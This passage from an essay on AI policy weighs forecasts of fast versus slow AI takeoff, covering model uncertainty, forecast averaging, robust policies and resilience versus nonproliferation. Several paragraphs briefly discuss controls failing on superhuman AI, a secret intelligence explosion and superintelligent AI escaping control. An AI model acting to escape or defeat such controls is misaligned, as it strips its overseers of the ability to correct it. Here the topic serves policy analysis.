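Both sides want better measurements than these. At the end of their joint statement in Asterisk, they said they were working together on metrics that would show which of the two futures was approaching before it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which now tests AI agents, into the early warning system described above. They say its purpose is to measure the present, not to predict. They think much forecasting effort is wasted without better measurement, because nobody can establish afterwards who was right.

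Narayanan suggested a broader test to Cotra. Forecasting tournaments tend to use narrow questions with clear answers, but "the external world sets a speed limit on AI" is too broad to be one. He proposed collecting many indicators and predictions for each worldview, gathering data, and letting people judge which worldview fits it better. This would cover more of the dispute than any single question, but the judges would bring their own frameworks and again face the problem of how to read the signals.

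Five independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would together multiply the odds by about 98, enough to take a doubter from 10 percent to above 90. But five coding benchmarks aren't independent, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others, and together they may provide little more evidence than one. A better set would include the sort of evidence Narayanan named, such as skills learned in a laboratory that work outside it, along with records of how long organisations take to reorganise once a capable system is available. Both teams would have to write down their probabilities before seeing the results.

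## Forecasting and acting while the structure is in dispute

Governments will have to make decisions about AI long before anyone shows whether Ana's framework or Chloe's is right. A forecaster who is unsure can still combine the forecasts from both into one probability, and a policymaker can look for measures that are worth taking under either framework.

### Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong

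Suppose a task-automation model gives a 90 percent chance of a fast takeoff, meaning here one that takes less than five years. That figure holds only if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific reports on catastrophic risks, and correct for it with a formula from basic probability theory:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

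X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. If a forecaster trusts the model at 60 percent and would put a fast takeoff at 10 percent without it, the overall probability is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The probability is 10 percent rather than zero because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. AI might take off quickly by a route that the model leaves out.

Ord and his co-authors were mainly worried about very low estimates of risk, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about an argument makes a very low or very high estimate less extreme.

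It also limits how much a model can change someone's mind. According to the blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an argument you are 99 percent sure is sound can lower your probability that its conclusion is false by at most a factor of a hundred, however small a probability the argument itself gives. The forecaster who has 60 percent trust in the takeoff model will end up between 4 and 64 percent whatever the model outputs. Better parameter values can only move the forecast within that range.

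Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations to estimate how far to trust it. They consider the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty too crude, because it leaves out arithmetical mistakes and failures of the background theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time.

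For takeoff, the theory might be that automated research leads to AI with far greater ability and economic effect. A forecaster might give this theory a 70 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 90 percent chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations a 95 percent chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives about a 60 percent chance that all three are sound.

| What the forecaster learns | Trust in the model | Chance of a fast takeoff |
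|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 58% |
| The calculations are correct | 63% | 60% |
| The calculations are correct, and the model is adequate if the theory is | 70% | 66% |
| Only that the theory is adequate | 86% | 78% |

Finding a bug like the one in the old AI 2027 model is useful, but with these numbers it is far less useful than evidence about whether automated research changes the economy.

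If the rival view also has a model, the forecaster can use model averaging, which multiplies each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right and adds up the results. Suppose the task-automation model gets a weight of 50 percent and forecasts 90 percent, and a model of slow institutions gets a weight of 30 percent and forecasts 2 percent. The forecaster reserves the remaining 20 percent of the weight for the possibility that both models are wrong, and guesses 20 percent in that case. The total is 0.45 + 0.006 + 0.04, or about 50 percent. This gives the forecaster a usable number, although the weights don't explain anything about the dispute, as the discussion of nesting showed.

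### What is wrong with the weights

A forecaster would normally use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights as evidence comes in. But the two camps expect much the same from the next few years, so for now the weights will stay close to where the forecaster set them.

There is also no good starting point, because AGI hasn't arrived and so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record of predicting it. That leaves no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the field, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Ord and his co-authors admit that accurate values for their formula are rarely available, and that the probability if the argument fails is especially hard to estimate. They reply that crude values are often enough, which is true when the question is whether a risk is nearer one in a billion or one in a million. Crude values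 are less useful for takeoff, where trusting the model at 30 percent gives a probability of 34 percent and trusting it at 80 percent gives 74 percent.

Adding more models should help, because it is less likely that all of them are wrong. Physicists used several arguments this way in the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

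Agreement between takeoff models rarely raises confidence as much as it would if their errors were independent. Suppose two models both give an outcome a 90 percent probability, and the forecaster trusts each model at 60 percent and would forecast 10 percent if both were wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 16 percent, and the second model raises the overall forecast from 58 to 77 percent. If both would fail for the same reason, the second model adds nothing and the forecast stays at 58 percent. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

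People even disagree about how to average forecasts. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some favour the simple mean and others the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. For the final medians from the eight-week search for cruxes, 0.12 percent and 20 percent, the simple mean is 10 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent. Ord's formula requires the simple mean because its weights are probabilities that an argument is sound, but a policymaker pooling two groups' opinions has to choose between the two methods.

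Averaging the forecasts of different models can describe a future that nobody expects. If one model predicts a takeoff of 2 years and another predicts 40, giving them weights of 60 and 40 percent produces an average of about 17 years. A government that planned for 17 years would be far too late if the first model were right, and might waste much of its effort if the second were. The median is no safer, because it jumps from 2 years to 40 when the weight on the faster model falls from 51 to 49 percent. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, the mean or median forecast may tell decision-makers little.

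Forecasters can avoid the mistake of averaging dates by reporting both possibilities and the probability they assign to each, and by saying that 17 years is unlikely. This doesn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the worldviews can't be blended at all, but reporting two futures side by side doesn't blend them.

### How exact the probability has to be

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A reliable probability comes either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. They argue that AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments that vary by orders of magnitude.

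*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who manage risks usually have to work with such judgments. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to cite either. When people have to choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and it also depends on a judgment about the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let others check later who was right.

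This reply is strong for decisions about spending. Suppose a government can train a team of AI inspectors for 3 billion dollars, and the team would prevent 10 billion dollars of damage in a fast takeoff and none otherwise. The team is worth the money if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 30 percent. A government that refuses to name a probability and doesn't hire the inspectors is acting as if the chance were below that. Suppose also that the chance of a fast takeoff is 90 percent if the forecasting model is sound and 10 percent if it isn't. The overall chance is then above 30 percent whenever the probability that the model is sound is above 25 percent. Officials who put that probability at 40 percent and officials who put it at 80 percent can agree to hire the inspectors without settling their disagreement about the model.

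The reply is weaker when people disagree about whether a policy prevents damage or causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is usually true of restrictions on AI, whose consequences are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking that rule. These are good reasons not to base the decision on a single calculation. But their claim that restrictions would make AI more dangerous in the long run is also a forecast from a disputed framework, so it deserves the same doubt.

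### Measures that both sides support

The alternative is to choose policies that do well whichever framework is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call this robustness, and ask for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

The joint statement in Asterisk contains several such measures. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to disclose their safety precautions, and independent auditors would test systems during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get a legal safe harbour to look for faults without being sued. Governments would hire people who can evaluate models and track AI's abilities and its spread through the economy. Both teams also say today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

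The two teams can agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, even though they disagree about whether one is likely. Monitoring would waste little effort if no explosion happened, and a secret one would leave no time for oversight. The companies' disclosures to governments could also give forecasters the figures they need to estimate the return to research effort.

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams both want more research on alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, and both want controls that would work even if alignment fails. They disagree about whether those controls would be enough. The AI 2027 team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so considers alignment essential. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment doesn't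 even seem particularly hard. A government could satisfy both teams by funding both kinds of research, but it would face their disagreement when it had to decide whether a system with good controls and doubtful alignment was safe to release.

Governments can also decide now what evidence would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes several-week software projects on its own, planners should revise any assumption that they have a lot of time. They don't recommend automatic responses, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. They would base safety rules on what AI can demonstrably do, and base help for workers on observed effects on jobs. But a government can't build an unemployment system in a month, so even a policy of waiting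 for evidence requires years of preparation.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor base their own policy on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few actors through licences, export controls or bans on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses computer security as its main example. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at repairing it. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders use them too. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders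 for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

They object to nonproliferation because it depends on a single barrier, the high cost of training. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could remove the barrier, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

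The weak point is speed. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, while defenders often do. Schools, hospitals and power companies have to buy the new tools, train staff and repair old systems, and the normal technology view predicts that such organisations will change slowly. Their defences can keep up if AI's abilities grow gradually, but in a takeoff of a year or two they might arrive after the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these organisations will be at real risk, and conclude that work on their defences should start now.

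They report that the US federal government had taken no concrete action when they wrote, even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours for researchers, which both camps want. They blame a political system with too many veto points, and suspect that governments are drawn to restrictions partly because a president can impose them alone.

### When one side's remedy is the other side's danger

Most of the resilience programme should help under either view, but part of it might not. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition and open models, so that power doesn't concentrate in a few companies and defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Nonproliferation might help contain such an AI, but it would concentrate the market and create single points of failure.

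The invented scores below show how this affects a search for robust policies. Each score is a policy's benefit on a common scale. The last two columns give the probability-weighted average for people who think a fast takeoff is 58 percent likely and for people who think it is 10 percent likely.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Normal technology | Average at 58% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | +3 | +2 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
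| Licences for a few companies | +10 | −6 | +3.3 | −4.4 |
| Support for open models | −10 | +5 | −3.7 | +3.5 |

Audits help in both futures, so people who expect either one can support them. But a government that has introduced audits must still decide what to do about licences and open models, and that decision depends on how likely each future is, which the government had tried to avoid estimating. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the policies' scores, because they think nonproliferation would make even superintelligence more dangerous by encouraging companies to build more autonomous systems under central control.

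Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautious support for open models, with readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can later withdraw a subsidy or merge two regulators, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If takeoff is fast, the change of course may come too late. Licences can also be hard to reverse, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand state power.

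The conflict now affects an actual policy proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Larsen, quoted in the article, wants superintelligence to take many years to develop, perhaps a decade, rather than one. Other countries could verify a slowdown only if governments controlled who trained the largest models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such control would require increasingly harsh measures as training became cheaper.

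Some researchers estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and see this as a reason to put the effort elsewhere. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could accept the estimate and conclude that nonproliferation is worth the effort, because six months is 2 percent of a 25-year transition but half of a one-year transition.
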